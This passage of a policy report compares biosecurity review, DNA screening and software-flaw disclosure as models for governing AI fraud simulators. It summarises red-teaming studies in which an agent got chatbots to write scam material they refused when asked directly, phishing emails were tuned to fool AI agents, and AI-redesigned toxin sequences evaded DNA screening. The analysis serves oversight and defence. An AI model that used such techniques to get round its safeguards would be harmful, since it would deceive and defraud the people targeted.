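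The body also receives the declarations from researchers who answered "not applicable", and it may audit up to 25% of them each year at random. If it audited the full 25% and recognised every false declaration it audited, a researcher who filed one false declaration a year would have about a 32% chance of going undetected for four years (0.75⁴). But there is no minimum audit rate, so the real chance could be much higher.

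Review continues after the grant. Researchers must keep checking their work against the definition, and the panel must examine a reviewed project's safeguards at least once a year. If an experiment may have produced a banned outcome, the researcher must stop and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. After a breach, a researcher or a whole institution can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences grants for up to five years.

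The policy kept much more of the old system than its title suggests, and its seven outcomes closely match the seven effects in the 2012 rules. The important change is that the government dropped the list of agents, so the definition now applies to any microbe or biological toxin that can do harm.

### What is in force in December 2026

The new policy has formally replaced the 2024 one, but the system for reviewing projects may not exist yet. Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the federal body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to universities. It is unclear whether they met either deadline. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to appoint their panels.

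The pause under the 2025 order continues until both the guidance and the body exist. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, promised in a notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), to process the flagged projects once both exist. Until then, 40 projects remain suspended from 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*.

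### Gaps in the coverage

The ban applies to federal money. An institution that takes any federal life sciences funding must also look for risky projects paid for privately and report them once a year. The government would therefore now learn of a case like Boston University's, but could not stop it by withholding a grant. The government strongly encourages, but does not require, companies with no federal funding to set up similar checks, and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal money later. A working group will consider wider rules, but the government accepts that a complete ban needs new law.

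Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. A scientist can develop software that designs a new pathogen without falling under the policy, unless the proposal includes plans to make the pathogen. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the advisory board had already considered software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the compromise, a government group that will watch developments in AI and biology but cannot forbid them.

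### Too strict, too lax or too vague

Lipsitch told *Science* that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", a remark reprinted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, was harsher and thought its drafters intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease.

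The chilling effect comes from an uncertain definition combined with a severe penalty. Gronvall said that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. A scientist who might lose five years of funding over an unexpected result has reason to pick a safer subject, even if the panel would have approved the original one. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness.

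Officials answered both camps. Jay Bhattacharya, who directs the National Institutes of Health, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that some research is too risky to pursue at all, and said that funding agencies would no longer evaluate their own work. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, wrote in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy was not meant to impede basic or applied research, and that it replaced several complicated and subjective standards with a single clear one.

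The independence argument is good. The claim of clarity is much weaker, because the policy doesn't quantify "substantial risk" or "non-trivial likelihood" and gives little help in weighing a likely benefit against an unlikely disaster. The projects paused under the 2025 order show how cautious officials can apply such broad wording when delay does them little harm. The paused work included research on tuberculosis, which scientists do not usually regard as a candidate for a dangerous outbreak because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen directly. Officials made those decisions before the new definition and without an independent body, so they don't show that the new system will make the same mistakes.

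### Screening orders for DNA

In biology, DNA sellers provide another checkpoint. A scientist who needs a gene often orders it online from a company that makes DNA to specification. The company can check who is buying and compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms. Epstein and colleagues found that firms began doing this voluntarily in the mid-2000s, using software that private groups had written. On 5 November 2026 the White House made the practice a condition of federal funding.

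Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a supplier qualifies by screening every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with approved software, checking its customers, reporting flagged orders and keeping records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screeners with simulated attacks. The testing matters because Microsoft researchers have found that screening software could miss AI-redesigned sequences. Desktop DNA printers must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised.

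Earlier rules relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) explains that the health and agriculture departments will now keep a public list of approved suppliers. The requirements take effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027.

The policy has the same gap as the pathogen rules, because a privately funded buyer can still go to an unapproved supplier. NTI adds that careful firms have had to compete with firms that skip the checks, and it wants Congress to merge two pending bills that would cover every seller. Some DNA makers agree, as do the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, who in June signed FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

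Specialists received the policy better than the July one. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises interviews from *Science*. In them, Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the job. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed it but warned that determined buyers could still find gaps. Gronvall noted that there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering it.

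*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would meet an effective check about 72% of the time. Someone who knew which suppliers didn't screen could evade checks far more often by ordering from them, so the organisation also wants policies and disclosures to keep that information uncertain. Its remaining target is that legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and easily.

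### What carries over to fraud simulators

Funding conditions reach few of the people who build fraud simulators. A five-year ban could deter a university team with a federal grant, but a company such as KnowBe4 earns its money from subscriptions. The DNA rule is a better model because it binds the buyers. Hospitals, universities and public agencies buy phishing tests, and many of them take government money. Requiring them to buy only from reviewed vendors would cover a good part of the market, even if no vendor applied for a grant. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends using federal purchasing this way for DNA, and suggests that access to the US market could spread screening abroad. A vendor that sells only to private firms would escape the rule, as a DNA supplier can.

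Biosecurity review is also too slow for software. Wolinetz (2024) told a US Senate committee that policy seldom moves as quickly as science, and software moves faster than most science. A vendor that updates its product weekly would release about 13 versions during one 90-day review. Reviewers would have to approve a set of abilities and limits and exempt ordinary updates. The vendor would return for another review when it added an important ability, such as live voice calls in a product that had only sent email. The duty to report a dangerous surprise within 24 hours would apply unchanged.

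The harm test needs more work, because the biosecurity rule is written for disasters large enough to disturb a health system or an economy, while fraud takes modest sums from many people. At the Heiding trial's rates, one campaign of 100,000 emails would take about $170,000, too little to affect an economy, but a hundred campaigns would take about $17 million. Reviewers would therefore have to add up losses across all victims and all copies of the tool. The risk is lower than with a virus in one respect, since a virus spreads by itself, whereas a stolen simulator does harm only while someone keeps running it.

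Fraud has no list of dangerous agents, but this does not rule out a similar review, because the July policy dropped its own list. Biologists can still rely on a legal definition of a biological agent, which excludes most of science. A fraud rule would have to define a fraud simulator in a way that excludes most other AI work, because the language model inside a simulator also writes ordinary business letters.

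DNA screening software works because dangerous sequences resemble known dangerous sequences, but a good phishing email can read just like an honest one, so a vendor of fraud simulations would gain little from inspecting the text. The vendor can still check the customer and, unlike a DNA supplier, can also check whether the customer controls the email addresses and phone numbers it wants to attack.

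Copying the exemption for computational work would defeat the purpose of the review, since fraud simulators are software and would all be exempt. The exemption is easier to defend in biology because someone still has to make the designed organism, and may have to order DNA from a company that screens orders, while a finished phishing program requires no laboratory work.

Advance review suits fraud simulators better than biology in one respect. A simulator's developer can test a prototype on consenting volunteers, debrief them, and give reviewers a measured success rate before release, while a virologist may have no safe way to find out whether a mutation makes a virus spread.

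The paperwork carries over with some changes.

| Step in the July 2026 policy | Version for a fraud simulator | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Written declaration by the researcher | A named executive or lead researcher states whether the tool meets the trigger | Federal penalties for false claims depend on federal money |
| Panel of at least five | A shared panel with fraud investigators, bank security staff and people who help victims | A small firm can't staff its own, and rivals may not want to show a shared one their products |
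| Risk-benefit assessment | Marginal uplift against measured benefit to defenders | Nobody has yet measured uplift against an ordinary chatbot |
| Mitigation plan | Limits on targets, voices, stored results and release of code | Useless once someone outside has the code or the model |
| Random audits | Auditors run the tool themselves and compare it with the declaration | They need access to a product that keeps changing |
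| Funding ban of up to five years | Removal from a public list of approved vendors | No effect on a vendor whose customers ignore the list |

### A trigger based on outcomes

A rule would need a trigger that catches a powerful simulator and ignores a lecturer's sample invoice. Following the July policy's two-part form, it could read:

Makers must obtain an outside review before they build, sell or publish a fraud simulator if misuse of it could cause serious harm and if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial chance of achieving any of these outcomes:

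1. deceiving clearly more people than the best tool already open to the public
2. cutting the cost or labour of each attempt to a small fraction of that tool's
3. conducting a conversation, without human help, from first contact to a request for money, credentials or access
4. imitating a real person well enough to convince people who know them
5. improving its attacks from records of how real people, or defences in actual use, responded
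6. defeating a check that banks or employers rely on more often than existing tools do

Serious harm means large total losses across all victims and all copies, or smaller losses to people who could not recover from them. Fixed scripts and single teaching examples are exempt. Tests on invented people in a closed system are also exempt until the maker releases the attacking model.

The cost item covers tools that only make familiar frauds faster and cheaper.

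Of the tools described earlier, KnowBe4's older test is exempt because it plays a fixed recording. Its new AI caller meets the conversation item and would need a review if misuse could cause serious harm. The simulated world that He, Han and colleagues used to train agents stays exempt as long as they do not share the attacking model. The agent that befriended volunteers for a week and then asked them to install an app would probably need review under the conversation item, even though the app was harmless.

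ScamGPT-J predicts a scammer's next line in order to warn the user. It is harder to review because a programmer could probably connect it to a messaging account and use it to run scams. A reviewer could clear it in an afternoon if someone had shown that it deceives people no better than a general chatbot.

The email tool from the Heiding trial cost about a thirteenth as much per target as a human expert. But the trigger compares a tool with the best public alternative, so the published results can't settle the cost item.

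Words such as "clearly" and "substantial" would also bring back the vagueness that scientists complained about in the July policy. Numerical thresholds would help but would create odd results at the boundary. If "clearly more" meant at least ten percentage points, the rule would exclude the AI-tailored emails in the field test by Czybik and colleagues, even though they more than doubled the click rate, from 3.9% for generic emails to 10.0%. A rule based on ratios would cover them, but it would also cover a tool that raised a success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

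To reliably detect a ten-point rise from a click rate of about 54%, a trial needs nearly 400 people in each group, about 15 times as many as the Heiding trial had. A large vendor could run such a trial on consenting customers in a week, but a doctoral student could not. The rule could let a maker skip the trial by assuming that the tool meets the trigger and going straight to review. A small team would spend some time on the review but avoid the expense of proving how dangerous its tool is.

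## Disclosing fraud techniques by the rules for software flaws

Biosecurity rules are meant to stop dangerous work before it begins. People in software security expect somebody to find a weakness anyway, so their rules focus on what the finder should do next. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the weakness, then tells the public after an agreed delay. Some fraud researchers now explain their publishing decisions in these terms, but coordinated disclosure suits some fraud techniques much better than others.

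### From private report to publication

Google Project Zero (2019), which looks for flaws in widely used software, has published some of the clearest rules for disclosing them and last revised those rules in July 2025. When the team finds a flaw, it sends the software's maker a private technical report, and the maker has 90 days to give users a fix. If the fix arrives in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later, so that people can install it first. If the maker needs up to 14 more days and commits to a date, the team may wait, but it publishes by day 120 at the latest. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the maker gets seven days.

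Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week, giving the maker, the product and the deadline but no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the change for the team, called the notices "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Willis explained that a chip company may finish a fix long before the phone companies that use its chips pass it on to customers. With an early notice, the phone companies know to ask for the fix. Willis expected the notices to bring some makers unwelcome attention.

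Project Zero adopted disclosure deadlines because letting software makers choose when details came out had not worked. Its researchers had done this for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. Under the deadlines, the team had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws before a patch was available, as of July 2025. One maker responded 40% faster over seven years. These are the team's own figures, but the effect is plausible, since a company that knows the publication date has a reason to hurry.

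The system still has delays at the end. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public tracker, listed 44 reports within their deadlines on 3 November 2026, 33 of them sent to Apple. Six more had passed the deadline unfixed, five of them concerning Google's own Android and Pixel products. The tracker also listed 57 flaws that makers had fixed, but the team did not know when 46 of those fixes had first reached a user's device.

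### Flaws that governments keep

A government that finds a flaw can also keep it secret and use it for spying or police work. The United States decides such cases through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw nobody has made public submits it to a board drawn from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury, Homeland Security and the CIA. The board considers how many people rely on the software and how badly an attacker could hurt them. It weighs this against the flaw's value to spies, police and the military, and also considers the effects on American companies and foreign relations.

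If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government normally aims to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If the board decides to keep it, it reviews that decision each year. Agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can keep a flaw out of the process. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which the board had considered in earlier years, but it did not publish how many it kept.

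EternalBlue, the Windows exploit behind WannaCry, shows the danger of keeping a software flaw secret. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, but WannaCry still spread through computers whose owners had not installed the fix.

Fraud techniques have no review board like the one for software flaws. That board's membership is the part worth copying, because agencies that want a flaw fixed have to argue each case with agencies that want to use it. The maker of a fraud simulator usually decides alone whether to disclose a technique.

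### Who gains from published exploit code

Project Zero argues that its publications help attackers little. A report usually covers one of the several flaws that attackers must combine, and turning it into a working attack takes skill they could apply to other flaws. The team also releases sample code that triggers the flaw, which helps defenders test a fix and recognise an attack. It has seen no substantial difference in opportunistic attacks between flaws it published before a patch and those it published after. But it accepts that criminals could quickly reuse a complete, working chain of exploits.

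The team is defending its own practice, and Willis (2021) acknowledged that others worried quick release might cause opportunistic attacks. Independent research partly supports that worry. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on such flaws rose by as much as 100,000 times. The increase looks so large partly because the early attacks were rare and carefully aimed.

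Disclosure also speeds up the defence. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Neither study separates exploit code from a plain description of the flaw, so whether the two have different effects remains open. Together the studies suggest that publication speeds up both attackers and defenders, and that the outcome depends on how soon users install the fix.

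In 2026 AI made software flaws much easier to find, and fixes did not keep up. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 flaws recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, but because the total doubled, the number exploited roughly doubled too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists those its AI has found. The ledger marked 217 as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Some of those reports were probably recent, but the maintainers of a small project can't handle reports as fast as a model writes them.

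Easier discovery also weakens the reason for waiting 90 days to publish a flaw. The delay protects users if few people besides the finder know about the flaw. When thousands of people run the same models over the same code, several may find the same flaw in the same month, and some of them won't report it. Shorter deadlines would give those people less time to exploit it, but software makers with thousands of reports waiting need longer ones.

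### A weakness that nobody owns

The disclosure rules for software flaws assume a maker who can change the product. An email that sounds like the recipient's manager exploits trust that the firm needs to function, and no update can remove that trust.

Project Zero's rule is to publish a flaw's details at once if the maker says it can't or won't fix the flaw. Applied literally to persuasive techniques, the rule would always require immediate publication, because nobody could ever promise a fix. Threatening to publish after a deadline would also fail, since publishing a persuasive technique embarrasses no one in particular.

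Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) saw this problem early in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security. Critics also drew on ideas from software security to argue for immediate release, saying that secrecy doesn't work, that bad actors would build their own models, and that defenders need to study the attack. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and published it to show that holding it back was futile.

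Shevlane and Dafoe argue that these conclusions hold for software for reasons that may not apply to AI. They compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the published work but not to have produced it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". How much it helps defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

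Software does well on the last two points. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Physical locks do badly on both. In 2003 a software researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility.

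Fraud resembles the locks more than the software. Shevlane and Dafoe give the real example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of identity, and they would lose a useful habit if they stopped. Warning the public also has a drawback, because people who learn to doubt every message also doubt the true ones. Software that detects AI voices might have to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag ordinary conversations. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

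They measured nothing, and they allow that some social weaknesses have remedies, such as a callback rule. But this remedy weakens the case for publishing a simulator's details, because an employer can adopt the rule knowing only that voice cloning exists and works, and does not need the script. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about nuclear research, where a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker. Makers of fraud-detection software are an exception because they need realistic examples to train it on, but a researcher can give them the examples without publishing them.

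### Who could act on a private warning

A researcher following the software rules would have to find someone to warn. Makers of AI models are the closest match to a software company. If a simulator works by getting a commercial chatbot to write scams it should refuse, the chatbot's owner can change the model for every user at once and test the change on the examples in the report. This doesn't work for models people have already downloaded, because the developer can fix only the next version.

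Banks can act late in the fraud, when the victim makes the payment. A private warning might lead them to delay a certain kind of transfer or add a question to a form. They would need to know what the victim will say and do at the bank, but not the conversation that persuaded the victim to go there. Bank staff cannot recognise some frauds, though, because a customer paying a false landlord looks like a customer paying a real one.

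Telephone carriers can block numbers and make it harder for callers to display a false one, but if a laboratory simulator never places a call, there is nothing for them to block. Warning carriers is useful when the technique depends on a weakness in the phone network. Such a weakness is a software or engineering flaw with an owner, so the rules for disclosing software flaws fit it well.

The firms that fraudsters impersonate can change their own behaviour. For example, a bank can give its customers a simple rule against sharing security codes by phone only if it never asks for them that way. But fraudsters can impersonate another firm instead, so one firm's change may mostly move the fraud elsewhere.

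A warning is also more likely to leak when more organizations need it. Suppose a technique affects 100 banks, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the warning before publication. The chance of at least one leak is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), compared with 1% for a single software company. Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties for this reason, and also because sharing slowed the fixes and nobody applied consistent rules about whom to include. Banks already exchange warnings through FS-ISAC, the financial counterpart of the health group that joined the action against Cobalt Strike. It could pass on a short description of a new fraud, but sending a working simulator to so many members would be unwise.

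### How Microsoft handled a gap in DNA screening

The nearest completed example of disclosure for a simulated attack comes from biology, where Microsoft researchers found that DNA screening software could miss sequences redesigned by AI.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI safety with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker. They used AI to produce alternative genetic codes for the poison ricin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Nearly all of the potentially harmful ones passed the companies' screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At the workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute their paper on the work.

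According to Microsoft, the team instead spent ten months working discreetly with others on a fix. The larger experiment, run on computers, tested several screening tools. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that not all of the tools could reliably catch the redesigned sequences at first. The tools' makers wrote and installed patches during the project. Afterwards the tools caught an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences that scored as more likely, on computer measures, to keep the original protein's function. The group released a preprint in December 2024, and *Science* published the full paper in October 2025.

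Even then the group did not publish everything. Only approved users can get the more sensitive data and code, through a managed access service. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that IBBIS, a separate biosecurity organisation, runs the service. Applicants say who they are and what they want the material for, experts review the request, and approved users sign an agreement. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, so someone who needs a summary doesn't receive the software.

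The fix worked only partly. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* tested four patched tools on redesigned sequences split into short pieces. Two recognised pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved only after upgrades. Better software also can't help a seller who doesn't use it well. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes another test, in which 36 of 38 suppliers sent a made-up organisation with no laboratory enough fragments to rebuild the 1918 influenza genome.

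The method worked because the weakness was in software, a small group could write the patches, and the team could run the same attack again to measure the improvement. Some fraud techniques meet these conditions. If a simulator's cloned voice passes the voice check a bank uses to identify callers, the researchers could follow Wittmann's steps almost unchanged. They could tell the company that makes the check, help the company improve it, rerun the test and then publish, keeping the voices under managed access. They could do the same for techniques that get past mail filters and deepfake detectors.

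A technique that works only on people fails all three conditions. But splitting up a publication is still possible, because it doesn't depend on a patch. A team could publish its click rates and a summary of the method, and release the working system only to approved researchers. Czybik and colleagues did something similar with their phishing code.

### What three fraud papers released

Three recent papers handle the choice differently. *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) describes an AI agent that plans and conducts scam calls, and tests it on simulated victims. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan and colleagues made phishing emails more effective against AI agents. Xu and colleagues tested whether models could protect a renter during a suspicious conversation.

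| Paper | Published or promised | Withheld | Steps taken before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badhe | Design, success rates, a sample call | No stated policy on the code | No real calls or personal data; no mention of warning model makers |
| Tan and colleagues | Test software, and the instructions that make a model write the emails | The emails themselves | Fictional people and companies only; no private warning |
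| Xu and colleagues | All 300 conversations, the answer key and the scoring code (planned) | Records of manual checks, until complete | A promised review of dual-use risks, with no reviewer named |

ScamAgents is the clearest case for a private warning. GPT-4, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3 refused between 84% and 100% of direct requests for scam material, but only between 17% and 32% of requests made by Badhe's agent. The companies that owned these products could have tested and improved the safeguards that failed. A warning to Meta would have done less, since people run their own copies of Llama, but OpenAI and Anthropic could have changed their services. Badhe may have warned the companies, but the paper does not record it. Its ethics passage covers only how the simulation handled data, calls and personas.

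Tan and colleagues considered coordinated disclosure and decided against it. They reasoned that no deployed system had a single patchable flaw, because the failures came from the model, its instructions, its tools and the persuasive email acting together. They also argued that publication reaches the companies that build email assistants as well as the developers of the underlying models. The second argument is good, since a private note to a model developer would not reach hundreds of small firms.

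Their results weaken the first point, though. Susceptibility varied much more between agents than between the sets of instructions used to attack them. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email in a comparison of all six tailored sets, so at least one developer's model coped. When the researchers removed one persuasive approach from the general instructions, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 25% to 58%. The samples were small, but a developer could investigate a weakness that specific. The team could have sent its results to the developers of the worst performers, waited 90 days, and then published for everyone else.

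Tan and colleagues' choice of what to withhold is also odd. They withheld the finished emails, which are about invented people, but released the instructions, which can generate any number of new ones. They admit that a determined user could regenerate similar emails, and describe the withholding as friction, not a complete safeguard. Withholding the instructions and releasing a sample of emails would have created more friction, but it would have made the results harder for other researchers to check.

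The release planned by Xu and colleagues carries less risk because it would contain no attacker that could talk to a victim. A program assembled the conversations from a fixed plan, without an AI model, and the fraudster's lines never change. A criminal could copy the wording, but rental fraud is common and the stories are short. The paper already prints matched examples from one of the 20 rental settings. Xu and colleagues advise users not to combine the material with real listings, contact details or payment accounts, but nobody can enforce this after release. Their promised review would mean more if they had said who would conduct it and whether that person could refuse.

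### Whether attackers can already do it

Tan and colleagues justify publication by saying that the basic capability is already available to anyone who can repeatedly test emails against commercial models and score the results. Badhe similarly writes that the scam-call system needs no proprietary tools and that turning scripts into audio takes little technical expertise. In 2019, many people concluded from the same argument that withholding GPT-2 was pointless.

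The claim in AgentPhishing is probably true for a competent programmer, since a coding model can now write most of such a testing program. But Tan's own experiment shows that the testing matters: the unimproved emails barely affected Qwen3.7-Plus, while the improved ones nearly always succeeded. The release gives the results of that testing to people in the Goldilocks zone, who can paste instructions into a chatbot but can't build or run the testing program. The zone is shrinking as coding models improve, but nobody has measured how many fraudsters are still in it.

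Badhe's evidence supports a narrower claim, that the agent was no more convincing than criminals already are. Five people rated 50 of the agent's dialogues and 50 transcripts of real scam calls, and gave the real calls slightly higher scores for plausibility (3.6 to 3.4 out of 5) and persuasiveness (3.9 to 3.6). The paper demonstrates an ability to automate the calls, and the ratings don't show that criminals already had it. They also don't show that the agent would work by phone, because the experiments used text and the victims were simple programs with fixed behaviour.

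The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed had language models but not the kind of system Badhe built. The claim that attackers can already do this is therefore true of the parts but doubtful for the assembled tool.

Shevlane and Dafoe distrust a related excuse, that another group will soon publish the same thing. A researcher who relies on it treats everyone else's decision as fixed, when the others are reasoning in the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking which decision the researcher would want the whole field to make. The question is useful for fraud papers because each release adds to what is publicly available, so the next team can truthfully say that its own tool adds little. Over many releases, these small additions can add up to a large one.

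An author could support the claim by naming a tool that criminals were using before the paper appeared and comparing the two. Neither Badhe nor Tan and colleagues do this.

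## How vendors and AI labs control who uses their tools

Publishing a fraud simulator can't be undone, but a maker who sells access to one can check each customer before letting them in, limit what they do and close their account later. Many vendors rent the underlying language model from an AI lab, so the lab's rules apply too.

### Opening an account

A vendor first has to find out who wants to use its tool. In March 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning companies. Four of them, Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript, opened an account for anyone who gave a name and an email address, as Claburn reported in *The Register*. An email address is free, so this requirement would not slow a fraudster down, and it leaves the vendor with little to give the police later.

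AI labs apply stricter checks to people who want their riskier cybersecurity features. Under OpenAI's Daybreak programme, models refuse fewer requests from approved security workers. Individual applicants must pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also register a physical security key, so an intruder who steals the password still can't log in. A simulation vendor could copy that requirement, since a hijacked customer account would give an intruder working infrastructure for sending messages.

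Identity checks fail when the applicant uses a stolen identity, hides behind a front company or works for fraudsters inside a legitimate firm. The checking software can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to apply again. In its notice, OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected or mention misuse. OpenAI concedes on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Vetting also does not stop people who never apply, such as the criminals who cracked Cobalt Strike.

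### Proof that the targets belong to the customer

A real company with a real address can still use a simulator on another organization's staff. To prevent this, a vendor can send a code to an administrative address at the target's email domain, or ask the customer to add an entry to the domain's public DNS records. Only someone who runs the domain can pass either check.

Domain verification should stop an outsider, but it won't stop an attacker who has already taken over the company's email, or a junior administrator acting without permission. It also proves nothing about phone numbers, because a company that owns a domain doesn't own its staff's mobiles. CanIPhish's double opt-in deals with this by involving the person who will receive the call, but this also warns them that calls may come.

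Controlling a system is different from having authority to attack it. In-house red teams that apply for Anthropic's stronger cybersecurity features must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But Anthropic relies on the applicant's own statement and doesn't ask to see each approval.

Researchers could test how well simulation vendors apply such checks by posing as customers and naming a company they don't control as the target. In a similar test, 36 of 38 DNA suppliers sent material to a made-up organisation, which is a reason not to assume that simulation vendors apply their checks well.

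### Consent to clone a voice

A simulator that imitates a finance director needs permission from both the director and the employer. Owning a recording is not enough. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a study of how well AI models keep track of speakers, used licensed recordings, but the speakers had not been asked whether new speech could be generated in their voices. The study therefore offers the cloned audio only to approved, non-commercial researchers, who must agree not to impersonate anyone or pass the files on.

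Commercial services were less careful when Consumer Reports tested six of them with existing audio of one of its employees. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four did not take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The table combines press accounts of the results.

| Service | To open an account | Proof of the speaker's consent | How the proof held up |
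|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | More than a name and email address | A ticked box | No obstacle |
| Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Name and email address | A ticked box | No obstacle |
| Resemble AI | More than a name and email address | A recording made in real time | The researchers defeated it easily |
| Descript | Name and email address | A spoken consent statement | The strongest of the six, but fallible |

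No company was strict about both consent and account checks. Descript had the best consent check but one of the weakest account checks. NBC Miami called the consent check somewhat effective, while IT Brew (2025) reported that a user could easily bypass it. They may have differed on whether they considered other companies' products, since a user could fake the spoken consent statement with a less careful cloning service.

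The test is now 21 months old, and the six companies may have tightened their rules. It shows how easily someone could make an unauthorised clone, but not how many frauds a stricter check would prevent. Some developers elsewhere still rely on the customer's word. *Alania-2* (2026), a November report on a Turkish speech generator, describes two kinds of clone. For a "professional" clone, the speaker must read aloud live, and software checks that the voice matches. For an instant clone, the user only has to state that the speaker consents. The developers store this statement with the voice and admit that nothing else prevents misuse. The stronger check applies only to the better clone, which a fraudster calling over an ordinary phone line may not need.

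Simulation vendors can get consent for voice clones more easily than mass-market cloning services can. A customer typically needs only one or two executives' voices, so the vendor's staff could speak to each executive by video and record their consent, including which tests the clone is for and when the vendor must delete it. A service with millions of users couldn't afford the staff to do this.

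### Limits on what the tool sends, and to whom

After approving a customer, the vendor controls the payload, meaning whatever the message carries or asks for. A test email needs only a link that records clicks. KnowBe4's older voice test logs how many digits an employee enters, which is enough to score the test without keeping the PIN. Avoiding PIN storage is harder with an AI caller because the employee may say the PIN aloud, and unless the vendor removes it from the recording, the test produces a store of real PINs.

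OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose software can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to compare each action with the approved scope before it happens, block anything outside it, and ask a person when the case is unclear. If the checking system goes down, the software should do nothing. A voice simulator that followed this advice would check every number against the customer's approved list before dialling. But OpenAI leaves these checks to the simulator's vendor. OpenAI's approval covers access to the model and does not set the limits of any particular test, so the vendor alone decides whom the tool can reach.

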